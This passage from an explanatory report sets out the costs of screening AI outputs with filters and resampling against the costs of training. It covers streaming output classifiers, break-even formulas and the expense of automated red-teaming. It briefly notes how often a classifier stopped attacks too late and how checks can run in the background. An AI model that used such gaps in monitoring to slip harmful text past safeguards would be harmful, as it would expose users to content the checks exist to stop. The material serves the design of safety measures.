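Generating four answers took only 6% longer than generating one, because the processor had spare capacity. Generating 32 took five times as long as generating one. More processors could reduce the time, but the amount of computation would stay the same.

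Suppose this model has p = 50% and the developer adds the example filter, so a = 0.52. The average wait is about 525 seconds if the system draws one output at a time. Drawing in batches of four reduces the wait to about 305 seconds but takes 2.2 times as many draws. If several outputs in a batch pass, the system should return one of them at random, because returning the first to finish would favour short answers.

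Faster generation also has a market price. Bonggolto reports that OpenAI charges double for an accelerated version of Astra.

A filter that reads finished outputs adds another delay, because users see nothing until the model has finished writing. Sharma and colleagues' output classifier avoids this by updating its score at every token, so the system can show the text immediately and stop partway. In a test with 10,000 attacks, it stopped too late in 117 cases, when users would already have seen harmful text.

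Showing text immediately also makes resampling awkward, since the system would have to replace an answer the user has started to read. Checking in blocks is a compromise. OpenAI sometimes runs its slow check in the background while the user receives the answer, and can still intervene if the check finds a problem.

### When training pays for itself

Training can replace repeated draws with a single expense. Let T be the one-off cost of training, and suppose that it raises the acceptance rate from a₀ to a₁. The average cost of the draws for one answer falls from c/a₀ to c/a₁. After N answers, the developer has saved N × c(1/a₀ − 1/a₁). Setting this equal to T gives the break-even point:

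N = T / [c(1/a₀ − 1/a₁)]

If the developer keeps the filter after training, c should include the filter's running cost. The table uses illustrative values of T = $50,000 and c = $0.01.

| Acceptance rate before and after | Saving per answer | Answers needed to recover $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 50% | $0.18 | 280,000 |
| 50% to 99% | $0.0099 | 5 million |
| 80% to 99% | $0.0024 | 21 million |
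| 99% to 99.9% | $0.00009 | 550 million |

Raising the acceptance rate from 99% to 99.9% removes nine tenths of the rejections but saves less than a hundredth of a draw per answer. Even training that raised the rate from 99% to 100% would take 495 million answers to break even. The developer also has to reach that point before replacing the model. If the developer replaces the model after six months, breaking even requires about 28,000 answers a day for an increase from 50% to 99%, and about 3 million a day for an increase from 99% to 99.9%.

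The computation for a small fine-tuning run can be a minor part of T. Suppose a developer trains three times on 10,000 examples of 600 tokens each. A training step takes roughly three times as many operations as reading the same text, so the run uses about as many operations as 90,000 responses of that length. Reinforcement learning can cost more because the developer also pays for new outputs and for rewards, which cost Prasad and colleagues thousands of dollars even with cheap probes.

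Collecting examples can be expensive when acceptable outputs are rare. Getting 10,000 accepted outputs takes 10,000/a₀ draws. At c = $0.01 per draw, that costs $2,000 if 5% of outputs pass and $100,000 if 0.1% do. In the second case, having people or another model write the examples would probably be cheaper.

Testing adds to the cost of both training and filtering. OpenAI used the equivalent of over 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor to search automatically for ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed price of $1 an hour, this would cost over $700,000. Spread over billions of messages, that could be less than a tenth of a cent per message, but a company that sells a million responses would spend about 70 cents on each.

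Building a filter also takes one-off work. According to OpenAI, ordinary safety classifiers need thousands of labelled examples and must be retrained when the policy changes. A model such as gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as part of its input, so the developer can change the rules by editing a document. But it is slower and needs more computation for each check, and a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can be more accurate.

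The break-even formula counts only the cost of draws, which may be the smaller part of what training saves. Let u₀ and u₁ be the unwanted shares after filtering, before and after training, and let H be the damage done by one unwanted answer, in dollars. The saving per answer is then

c(1/a₀ − 1/a₁) + H(u₀ − u₁)

Suppose training lowers p from 20% to 10% and the example filter's error rates stay the same. The acceptance rate rises from 80.2% to 89.6%, and the share of accepted answers that are unwanted falls from 1.2% to 0.56%. Counting only the savings from drawing fewer answers, the developer needs 38 million answers to recover $50,000. If each unwanted answer also does $1 of damage, the developer needs 6 million, and at $10 of damage, about 710,000.

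Training can also make a model less capable, which offsets the money saved by drawing fewer answers. If an acceptable answer is worth $1 and training makes each one 0.5% less useful, the developer loses half a cent per answer. That loss is about half of what the developer saves on draws when training raises the acceptance rate from 50% to 99%, and about 55 times the saving when training raises the rate from 99% to 99.9%.
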